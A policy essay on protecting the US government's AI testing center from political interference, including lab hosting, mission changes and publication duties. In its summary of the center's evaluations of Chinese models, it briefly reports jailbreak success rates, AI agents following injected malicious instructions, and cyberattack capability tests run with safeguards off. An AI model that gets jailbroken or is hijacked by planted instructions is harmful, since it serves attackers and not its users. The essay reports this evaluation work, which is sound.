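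The testbeds would provide some protection from political change, although neither proposal presents them that way. Test code, secure computers and people who know how to use them would exist in two departments, so losing one team wouldn't destroy everything. An administration could still tell both departments to stop. It could also put little effort into the program, because under the Senate bill the two agencies "may" use the laboratories' computers and expertise to run tests.

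The Federation of American Scientists would also keep its proposed center, which is much larger, in the Commerce Department and borrow computing from the Energy Department's laboratories. Some tests need a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model. The proposal therefore calls for a core facility with no connection to outside networks, secure enough to resist a hostile state. Less sensitive tests would run on the laboratories' computers. Until the core facility was ready, the center would use classified computing at the laboratories.

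The facility wouldn't need to be very large. The Federation cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, while Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, has 2,560 chips that combine a processor with an AI accelerator, so the testing cluster would have 5% to 20% as many. But Venado is also used for weapons research, and the center would have to compete for time on it. That is a good reason to want a small dedicated machine even if the laboratories are willing to help.

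### A dedicated AI center, or a move to Energy

Neither H.R. 9363 nor S. 3952 would create an FFRDC dedicated to AI testing. Researchers at Stanford suggested in 2021 that FFRDCs could initially host a national AI research resource, but that resource was meant to give academics computing power and data. A testing center would need a sponsor, probably NIST or the Energy Department. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Defense Department from creating new FFRDCs.

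The sponsor would have to show that nobody else could do the work as effectively. Private companies that test AI models could easily object, since contractors have long complained that FFRDCs take work they could do. Choosing an operator could also be slow and expensive. The Energy Department estimated in 2009 that a competition for one of its laboratories took about 18 months and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. Bidding to run a smaller center should cost less, but even $1 million would be a lot to spend on the chance to run a $20 million operation.

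Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving the existing center to the Energy, Defense or State Department. They reason that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with testing the products of fast-growing companies. Energy also has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. H.R. 9363 would keep the center in Commerce.

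In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, went further by proposing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department, require developers of the most advanced systems to take part before release, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The senators wanted Congress to have independent evidence about dangers such as loss of control and misuse by adversaries. The bill would give the department far more power than the US center has, but the energy secretary would run the program, and the president can dismiss the secretary at any time.

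If the center moved to the Department of Energy as an office at headquarters, its staff would still be civil servants with government pay, and a political appointee would still be in charge. The staff would gain the protections of the laboratory model only if they went to work for a laboratory's operator. They would then lose their status as officials, and with it much of their access to decisions.

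The complaint about Commerce's mission applies to Energy too. In November 2025 Trump put the department in charge of the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Because its main scientific program depends on companies' models, Energy may be no more neutral a place to test them than Commerce, which promotes business.

### The attempt to break up the atmospheric research center

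The National Center for Atmospheric Research is the best recent test of whether this model can withstand a hostile White House. The center, based in Boulder, Colorado, studies weather and climate and has a large supercomputer in Wyoming. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a nonprofit consortium of 129 universities, runs it for the National Science Foundation (NSF). According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NSF had renewed UCAR's agreement through 2028 with full support and no stated objections.

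The White House budget office still told the NSF in November 2025 to begin restructuring the center to fit "more closely with Administration priorities", according to court documents described by Scientific American. Russell Vought, the head of that office, announced the breakup in December and called the center one of the country's largest sources of "climate alarmism". Colorado Politics' *Universities sue to block dismantling of Boulder’s NCAR* (2026) reports that the NSF then invited proposals for restructuring the center's computing, instruments and training, and asked who might want to own its main laboratory building. The NSF also planned to transfer the supercomputer to the University of Wyoming.

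UCAR sued on 16 March 2026, claiming that the government was punishing Colorado over unrelated disputes. According to Eos' *UCAR Sues Federal Agencies*, these included the state's refusal to end mail-in voting and its prosecution of Tina Peters, a county clerk convicted over her efforts to overturn the 2020 election. UCAR also alleged that the agencies had cancelled agreements and imposed gag orders. At a hearing in May, the NSF's lawyer replied that the supercomputer transfer was only a proposal, so it was too early for a court to review it.

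On 1 June Judge R. Brooke Jackson temporarily blocked the transfer. Pampuro's *Judge keeps control of supercomputer with Colorado climate lab* reports that the judge concluded the NSF had already made a final decision, and that nothing in the agency's records showed dissatisfaction with UCAR's management. By then UCAR had lost several specialists, including eight from the supercomputing center.

According to UCAR (2026), the order preserves the existing arrangement for the supercomputing center but doesn't settle what happens to the rest of the institution. In August a large environmental group sued separately to block the closure of the research center, calling the closure "politically motivated" (Kusnetz, 2026, *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*). UCAR was still managing the center on 21 October, under an interim president (Merket, 2026, *UCAR and NSF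 NCAR researchers honored by AMS and AGU*).

The case shows one advantage of an outside operator. UCAR is a separate legal body with contracts and employees to lose, so it could sue the government in its own name, and it won a court order in 11 weeks. NIST's AI experts can't sue the Commerce Department on behalf of their office. But the judge relied heavily on the NSF's failure to justify its decision, and a more patient administration could conduct a review, write down its reasons and let an agreement expire.

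An operator also has to be willing to resist political pressure. UCAR's main job is to run this one center, so it had little to gain by giving in. A university or company with many other federal contracts might decide not to risk them in a dispute over a small AI testing program.

### MITRE's losses

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, cancelled more than $28 million of MITRE's contracts, and in April MITRE announced that it would lay off 442 people in Virginia. The cancelled contracts were worth only about 1% of the roughly $2.4 billion that, by Gallo's figures, MITRE's six FFRDCs received for research and development in fiscal 2024. They came to only about $63,000 per person laid off, which suggests that MITRE was reacting to other losses or expecting more.

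The same month, MITRE warned that the government's contract for the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program was about to expire. The program gives each publicly known software flaw a standard number, so that security teams know they mean the same flaw. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that pays for the program, extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment.

MITRE kept all six of its centers, which were still on the government's list in February 2026. The sponsoring agreements lasted, but they didn't protect every job or project at the centers. An AI testing program could be cut in the same way, because the Energy Department could keep Oak Ridge open for decades but stop paying its AI testers.

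### Gains for staff and computing

The strongest evidence for the laboratory model comes from the mass dismissals of February 2025. The administration dismissed up to 350 federal employees of the NNSA, then reversed most of these decisions within days. Scientists at the NNSA's laboratories weren't federal employees, so the dismissals didn't apply to them. An AI tester at Livermore or Los Alamos would have kept working, while a newly hired tester at NIST would have worried about being dismissed during probation.

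Laboratories can also pay more than the civil service, though probably not as much as the leading AI companies. Many of their employees already hold security clearances and could begin the classified part of a project while a new AI specialist waited for one.

Both NIST and the Energy Department reportedly have poor facilities. The Federation of American Scientists repeats reports that NIST's offices are "crumbling", and Gallo cites a 2024 government report that rated nearly 40% of Energy Department facilities as substandard or inadequate. Los Alamos has also had serious security failures. In 2004 the mishandling of classified data and a laser accident shut it for seven months, at a cost of $370 million. Developers would want to know about that record before giving the laboratory a model's weights.

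Laboratories also have support in Congress, because they bring jobs to particular districts and the representatives of those districts defend them. Chuck Fleischmann, a Republican whose Tennessee district includes Oak Ridge, chairs the House subcommittee that writes the Energy Department's budget, although he will lose the chair when Democrats take over in January 2027. NIST's AI center is too small to matter to any local economy. But ties to a state can also make a center a target, if UCAR is right that the government attacked its center to punish Colorado.

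### Control, distance and commercial ties

A laboratory's director works for its operator, but the Energy Department normally has to approve the appointment. If the White House had objected to Collin Burns as head of an AI program at a laboratory, it could have asked the department to pressure the operator. An operator with a contract worth billions would have good reason to comply. The department can also rename a laboratory, as it did in December 2025 when the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, with $848 million in federal research spending, became the National Laboratory of the Rockies.

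Critics from the left and right have complained since at least 2013 that the Energy Department requires its laboratories to get advance approval for too many decisions. Employing experts outside the government therefore doesn't guarantee them much independence in their daily work. Their publications are also vulnerable, because the sponsor controls classified results, and UCAR's allegation of gag orders suggests that even unclassified climate research can come under pressure. A laboratory probably couldn't have ignored the instruction that stopped the US center's publications in June 2026.

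Placing experts in a laboratory or research center also makes them easier to bypass. Laboratory employees can advise the government, but federal rules reserve policy decisions for government officials. H.R. 9363 would give the center's director a seat in interagency processes, which would be hard to give to a contractor. A finding from Los Alamos would normally pass through a program office and the energy secretary before it reached the people deciding what to do about an AI model.

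Commercial partnerships are a harder problem because they also supply some of the laboratories' expertise. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on the Venado supercomputer for scientists at three weapons laboratories. That July, Livermore announced it would offer Claude to about 10,000 staff. In December 2025, the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organisations for the Genesis Mission, including all five developers that submit models to the US center.

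A laboratory that relies on a company's software has something to lose by reporting that the software is dangerous. So does its sponsor, and the rule against organizational conflicts of interest leaves much of the judgment to the sponsor. The laboratory's agreements with AI developers don't prove that it would hide a bad result, and using a model every day may even help its scientists find weaknesses. But a separate testing team, with its own budget and no role in buying AI products, would reduce the conflict of interest. It could also publish a list of the laboratory's agreements with each developer whose model it tests.

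The government would still need experts of its own. The FFRDC rules require the sponsoring agency to have experts who can judge the center's work objectively, and someone in government has to notice when a test is badly designed or a company's explanation is wrong. The most sensible division would leave a core team at NIST to choose the questions, deal with developers and advise officials, while one or two laboratories run classified tests and keep working copies of the testing tools. If an administration emptied the NIST office, the laboratories could help a successor rebuild it, but they couldn't make the White House listen in the meantime.

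## Does a security mandate keep the support of both parties?

Another way to protect the center is to give it work that neither party wants to stop. Hardly any politician objects to finding out whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether a Chinese model is risky for American companies to use. The word "safety" is more divisive. Many Republicans came to associate it with the Biden administration's wider plans for AI, and Lutnick removed it from the institute's name in June 2025.

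A security mission seems to win votes in Congress. It has done much less to protect the center from the rest of the executive branch, because officials who treat AI testing as a security matter can easily conclude that the security agencies should control it.

### From safety to security

In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced that the institute would lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust". Its tasks included standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also lists reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy. When the department published the institute's strategy in May 2024, Secretary Gina Raimondo said she wanted the rules on AI to come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust".

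Lutnick's June 2025 list was narrower. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the center would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to study how widely people use foreign AI systems, and whether adversaries' systems contain backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control them. H.R. 9363 would keep most of this list and rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

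| Subject | Institute, 2023–24 | Mission of June 2025 | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes, among others | Yes, as the main focus | Yes, as the main focus |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department led | Not listed | Yes |
| Adversaries' models | Not an announced task | Added | Yes |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Dropped | No |
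| Discrimination and privacy | Yes | Dropped | No |
| Resisting foreign regulation of US companies | No | Added | No |

Some of the dropped work may continue elsewhere. The House Science Committee approved another bill, on standards for determining the origin of digital content, the same day it approved H.R. 9363, Roll Call reported. Neither Lutnick's list nor H.R. 9363 includes a replacement for the work on discrimination.

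H.R. 8516, one of the rival bills in the U.S. Congress, keeps the word "safety" in the center's purpose, which covers the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems. The tests might well be the same under either bill, since a test of whether a model helps with a chemical weapon concerns both safety and security.

### Who supports the center

H.R. 9363 has six Republican sponsors, including Obernolte, and two Democratic sponsors. One of the Republicans, Brian Babin, chairs the science committee and could have kept the bill off its agenda. The committee approved the bill unanimously. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* quotes him as saying that the bills passed that day would strengthen national security. The Senate bill, S. 3952, has two sponsors from each party.

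The Senate bill's history gives some support to the idea that "safety" was an obstacle. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* reports that its sponsors hoped to attach the 2024 version to the annual defense bill, but a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz of Texas, objected. The office was then still Biden's AI Safety Institute. Cruz now chairs the committee that received the 2026 version, so the sponsors still need to win him over.

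Outside Congress, the coalition is broad but its members want different things. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office, collects endorsements of the Senate bill. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, wants NIST to write guidance and benchmarks and assess national security risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, emphasizes standards and testing at the national laboratories. The Alliance for Secure AI supports the bill but wants Congress to follow it with legislation on AI's effects on workers and families. Because the bill covers a wide range of tasks, these endorsements don't show that the same groups would prefer an office limited to security.

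OpenAI asked in June 2026 for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, according to Hindustan Times. But developers have reason to prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator, and some might stop supporting the center if it gained power over their products.

The administration has endorsed the security mission too. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center a leading role in assessing national-security risks from AI models. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who saw the survival of the institute's core mission in 2025 as reflecting bipartisan support.

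The best evidence of Republican support is a letter that criticized a Republican White House. On 26 June 2026, Senator Ted Budd (2026) of North Carolina asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the center keep working and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He praised the center for publicly comparing Chinese and American models and for exposing security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. This work on foreign models gave him a reason his own party could accept for defending the center.

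Interest in that work is unlikely to fade soon. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese models widely, often in ways that are hard to track. It warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave, which is a good argument for a government office with better tests.

But the support has produced little money or protection so far. The committee approved H.R. 9363 about two weeks after the first reports that officials had stopped the center's publications, but the bill still left publication optional and authorized only a small budget. Neither party gives up much by voting for a small office that can't regulate anyone. Budd's letter was a more serious effort, but it didn't restore normal publication either.

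### What the tests of Chinese models found

Trump's plan also directed the center to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The first appeared in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies. Its main findings were:

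- The best American model solved over 20% more of the cyber and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models responded to 8%.
- AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.
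- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that the Chinese models were labeled "adversary AI".

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a "political hit piece". He develops models without safeguards, so he has a stake in the dispute. He argues that the center found no backdoors or data theft, and that it blurred the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China and running a downloaded model on one's own computer. He also complains that the evaluation left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama, and used private tests that nobody else can repeat.

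Hartford is right that a downloaded model doesn't have to send data to China. But the jailbreaking result doesn't depend on where the model runs, and a company that builds a product on an easily hijacked model has a problem even if none of its data goes to China. The center also tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, so it didn't compare DeepSeek only with closed products. Hartford's best point is that the center looked for Chinese political bias in the models and not for American bias. It did so because its instructions are to look for foreign influence in adversaries' systems, but its findings can be accurate even if politicians choose what it tests.

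For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a statistical method from school testing. It treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimated the ability of every model (θ) and the difficulty of every task (δ). The probability that a model solves a task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The center gave equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, then converted the results to an ability scale. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every 200 extra points triple its odds. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 has a 90% chance of solving, DeepSeek V4 would therefore have about a 40% chance.

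The center concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on a set of difficult science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language. An evaluator who wanted to show a larger gap could add more tests like PortBench. The center says it chose its benchmarks before it knew the results, which is a sensible safeguard, but outsiders can't rerun the private ones.

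The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the center probably has a political agenda. It notes that the center's chart shows a widening gap, while an index by the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. Different tests could explain much of this, as could the difference between measuring the gap in points and in months. If progress speeds up in both countries, the gap in points grows even if Chinese models stay eight months behind.

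The center has also published results that don't help the administration's case, which staff who merely wanted to please Lutnick could have left out. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best, but it later found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, and that it agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

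### An exception for Chinese models?

On 23 July 2026, weeks after officials told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations, NIST released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Moonshot model. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that powers the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of its target, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

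Together with NDTV's report of an assessment of GLM-5.2, this suggests that the halt still allowed some work on Chinese models. Britain's participation may also have made this assessment harder to hold back. Either way, the security mission seems to have protected the publications that were most useful to the administration. Selective publication is better than none, but it could give the public a distorted picture. In these results, the models most capable of carrying out a cyberattack are American, at least when testers switch off their safeguards. An official could present the same figures as proof of American leadership or as a warning about American products.

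H.R. 9363 could make this imbalance permanent. The House Science Committee's text would bar the center from publishing information from a developer without the developer's consent. The center can download many Chinese models without permission, but it depends on American companies for early access to theirs. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models. If lawyers treated the results of such evaluations as the companies' information, the center could report freely on Chinese models, while American developers would decide what the public learned about their own.

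### What a security mandate costs

The most direct drawback of a security mandate is that some work no longer fits the mission. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, argues in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the administration's focus on national security overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A model that rejects qualified job applicants because of their race could pass every test for biological weapons, and so could an AI agent that wastes a customer's money. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to check how safely agents act, even when they only book flights.

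These gaps probably result from the center's limited budget as well as its narrower mission. The center can pay for perhaps two dozen people, and spreading them across weapons, discrimination, consumer harm and employment might have left every team too small to do good work. But the narrower mission also affects which experts the center hires and what data it collects, so a later director who wanted to study hiring software would have to start almost from nothing.

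Secrecy is another drawback of a security mandate. According to Budd's letter, the June 2026 executive order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA in charge of a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Some classification is justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers. But classifying everything would keep outside scientists from finding mistakes in the tests.

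The center can still do some security work in public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) described DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. Scale AI published the test through its partnership with the center.

The order also shows how a security mission puts the center in competition with other agencies. If the center's main job is to find out whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, people will reasonably ask why the NSA, which has a far larger staff and access to secrets, shouldn't do it. Budd answered that the two should work together, with the NSA studying threats from hostile states while the center helps companies and outside researchers. Congress made a similar choice in 1987, when it gave NIST's predecessor responsibility for the security of civilian government computers after a presidential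 directive had expanded the NSA's role.

That arrangement lasted, but it didn't remove the NSA's influence. In 2013, after press reports that the NSA had weakened a method in one of NIST's encryption standards, NIST advised people to stop using the method, and it removed the method from the standard the following year. The AI center could face the same distrust if companies or foreign governments came to see its tests as really the NSA's work.

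A security mission can also draw the center into a dispute over a single company, as seems to have happened when Collin Burns lost the directorship during the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, he had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. If officials consider a company a security threat, they can easily come to suspect its former employees too.

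The damage did not stop Anthropic from renegotiating its testing agreement with the center while it was fighting the Pentagon in court. As a civilian office, the center may have kept that relationship more easily than the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would have.

### Can a narrow office widen later?

Supporters of a security mandate can reply that an office that survives can take on more work when politics allow, as the Food and Drug Administration did. Its first major law, in 1906, covered contaminated and falsely labeled products but didn't require companies to prove that a drug was safe before selling it. Congress added that requirement after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and in 1962 it also required proof that drugs work. Lawmakers could build on an existing agency each time, though they acted only after a scandal.

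An agency can survive politically and still lose the work that made it unpopular, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did with research on gun violence. In 1996 Congress barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money to promote gun control, and cut its budget by the amount it had spent on firearm research. The law didn't ban the research, but the agency largely stopped funding it, and Congress didn't provide dedicated money for it again until fiscal 2020.

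There are early signs that the center could follow the first path. The draft Great American AI Act, which would let the center license auditors, has sponsors from both parties. Cybersecurity Dive lists Florida Republican Scott Franklin, who also sponsors H.R. 9363, among them. But licensing would widen the center's powers more than its range of subjects. An auditor could check a company's plans for preventing catastrophes without looking at discrimination.

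Adding discrimination or labor effects to H.R. 9363 now could lose Republican votes, and the new Democratic majorities will still need some of those votes in the Senate. Congress can let the center study these effects without naming them in the bill. The bill would have the center measure risks from AI systems, "including" risks to national and economic security. The word "including" would let a later director study other harms without a new law, so the sponsors should resist any attempt to replace it with "limited to".

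## How could findings come out if the White House objects?

Congress could write the US center into law, fund it well and protect its staff, and still learn nothing from it. In June 2026, officials stopped the center's publications without closing it or dismissing anyone. The center kept testing models, but the results stayed inside the government.

Secret findings can have large consequences. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. The department took 18 days to lift the restrictions fully. Five Democrats wrote in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak finding. Without a published assessment, outside researchers couldn't judge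 whether the finding justified the order.

### What Congress asked in August 2026

The five senators sent their letter on 3 August to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked which officials judge the risks of AI models, what part the center and the NSA play, and whether independent experts can join the government's benchmarking. They didn't ask why the center had stopped publishing.

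Ten days later, Khanna asked the department to provide, by 1 September, its specific justification for blocking the assessments. He also cited reports that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the center was to publish such evaluations "as appropriate", so officials could leave the subject out without contradicting the plan.

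Neither the department nor the White House seems to have published a reply to either letter. Requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the public-records law, have been little more successful. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for documents on the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the national cyber director's office later refused to produce key documents despite the agreement.

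All six members of Congress belonged to the minority party, so they could only ask. From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees and can issue subpoenas, which legally require a witness to testify or hand over documents. Lau and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey's promise of so many subpoenas that Democrats will need "to plant new forests". But an administration can resist a subpoena for a long time. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and didn't hear his testimony until June 2021. An AI test result would have been useless after that long a delay.

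### A duty to publish

Congress could instead require the director to publish a report on every evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release. Secret details would go into a classified annex for the relevant committees. If officials withheld a report, the secretary would have to tell the committees which one and why. Under such a law, the instruction of June 2026 would have been unlawful, or the secretary would at least have had to explain it in writing.

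Courts could probably enforce this duty better than most of those in H.R. 9363, because someone denied a report that the law requires the government to publish may have the concrete injury needed to sue. For example, a 1990 law requires a national climate assessment at least every four years. When George W. Bush's administration missed the 2004 deadline, environmental groups sued. In August 2007 a judge ordered the government to produce the assessment by the end of the following May, and it did. The assessment was still almost four years late, so an AI law would need short deadlines.

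A law on AI testing should list the minimum contents of each report, such as the tests, the scores, and whether the testers had switched off the model's safeguards. A deadline alone doesn't guarantee a useful report. The State Department must report to Congress on human rights around the world by 25 February each year. In 2025 it published the reports in August, and they were much shorter and omitted several subjects that earlier editions had covered.

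Classification is a harder problem, because the president largely controls what counts as secret. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that the center was unlikely to keep sharing findings publicly if security agencies gained more control. Congress can require an unclassified summary, but officials could make it nearly empty. Members with access to secrets could at least compare the summary with the classified annex.

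The law should also require a copy of the reports to be kept outside the department. The department's web page announcing its May 2026 testing agreements was gone within six days, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The Government Publishing Office, which is part of the legislative branch, could keep the reports online even if the department removed them from its own website.

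### Reports to committees, inspectors and whistleblowers

H.R. 9363 would require the commerce secretary to report to two committees every year, but the report wouldn't have to include any evaluations. Congress lets some officials report to it more directly. For example, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who works inside the IRS, sends Congress reports that neither the Treasury nor the White House budget office may review first. The center's director could have the same right, and the law could require each report to go to the senior members of both parties.

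The executive branch has long disputed such clauses. In 2008 the Justice Department concluded that a similar rule for the Homeland Security Department's privacy officer couldn't stop the president from supervising what she sent to Congress. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling strengthens that argument. A safer clause might give the White House 15 days to attach comments and then require the director to send the report, though the president could still dismiss the director before the deadline.

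Scientific integrity rules forbid officials from suppressing or distorting research for political reasons. They are mostly agency policies, so the executive can rewrite them. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to return to their policies from before the Biden presidency and to put a political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations.

The Commerce Department showed how little these rules and an inspector general can achieve. In September 2019 Trump wrongly said that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama, and forecasters in Birmingham contradicted him. NOAA, the department's weather and ocean agency, then disowned the forecasters in an unsigned statement. An outside panel found in 2020 that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated its integrity policy, but he kept his post. The department's inspector general also investigated, complained that officials were obstructing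 publication of her report, and published it about ten months after the statement. An inspector general could establish who stopped the center's publications and tell Congress, but couldn't order the department to release a test's results.

Whistleblower law protects federal employees who disclose lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or a specific danger to the public. An alarming test result doesn't necessarily fit any of these. A 2012 law extended protection to employees who disclose censorship of research, but only if the censorship would lead to one of those harms. Employees must also use official channels to disclose classified information. The bodies that enforce the law are vulnerable too. In February 2025, Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which receives whistleblowers' complaints. The Associated Press reported that the former officials who described the center's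 new ties to the White House wouldn't give their names because they feared repercussions for current staff. A legal duty to publish would spare employees that risk, because releasing a report would be part of their job.

### The developers' veto

Under H.R. 9363, a U.S. House bill, the director could decide not to publish a finding about an unreleased American model, the developer could refuse consent, and security officials could classify the finding. The bill's consent rule covers any information that a developer shares with the director for the center's work.

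The rule makes sense because the Commerce Department gets access to models through voluntary agreements. A developer that feared for its secrets, or for its reputation just before a launch, could stop sending models. The center would then have less to publish or to tell the government in private.

But the rule seems broader than necessary. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization. Congress could let developers remove secrets from a report and delay it until the model's release, but not block the result. Similarly, when the Food and Drug Administration approves a new drug, it publishes its scientific reviews with the trade secrets blacked out. Unlike drug companies, AI developers take part voluntarily, so some might leave. However, Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic list vulnerabilities found by Britain's institute in their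 own documents, which suggests that they can tolerate some publicity.

The center could also avoid the rule by buying access to released AI models like any other customer. The government's car-safety agency buys the cars for its crash tests from dealers, so it doesn't need a manufacturer's permission to publish the results. But released models have their safeguards switched on, so testing them shows what an ordinary user can get out of them, not what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

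The draft's confidentiality clause also doesn't prevent the center from giving results to Congress, since it only restricts making developers' information public and using it to regulate them. The public-records law states that its exemptions don't justify withholding information from Congress. The sponsors could remove any doubt by adding one sentence requiring the center to send every completed evaluation to the two committees.

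### Evaluators the president doesn't supervise

All these duties would still apply to people who work for the president. Evaluators outside the executive branch could publish without his approval, though each depends on someone else.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | What it can publish | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office | Congress | Agencies must open most records, but companies needn't open models | Most of its reports, except classified parts | Congress |
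| Licensed private auditors | The developer | The developer, by contract or legal duty | What the contract or law allows | The developer or the licensing official |
| Clearinghouse auditors | Developers that opt in | Developers that opt in | Whatever rules Congress sets | Developers that leave, or officials who oversee it |
| State bodies | Mainly state taxpayers | Developers, as state law requires | What state law allows, without federal secrets | Congress or the courts |
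| Allied institutes | Foreign taxpayers | Developers, voluntarily | What their own government and the developer accept | Either of those, or the US Commerce Department |

A few AI experts at the Government Accountability Office could read the center's unpublished evaluations and tell Congress whether they are sound, without testing any models themselves. The office has had a science and technology team since 2019 and has a legal right to most agency records. An administration could still refuse to cooperate. The office sued for records from Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force in 2002 and lost, although Congress strengthened its right to sue in 2017.

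If Congress wanted the office to run its own tests, it would have to pay for computers and secure rooms, and either persuade or require developers to take part. It could also revive a specialist body like the Office of Technology Assessment, which it defunded in 1995. Congress, but not the president, could close either one. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the Government Accountability Office's budget by almost half, before Congress decided to keep the budget level.

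Private auditors already have more political support. Fathom, which advocates this approach, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the approach's supporters in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

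The main problem is that the developer controls money and access. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) found no agreement on who should fund the evaluators, how much they may see, or whom they should report to. Most of the specialist groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are small nonprofits. CNBC also reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had dismissed them for communicating with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was completing contracts with such evaluators. Whoever is right, evaluators learn much less if a developer's staff are afraid to talk to them.

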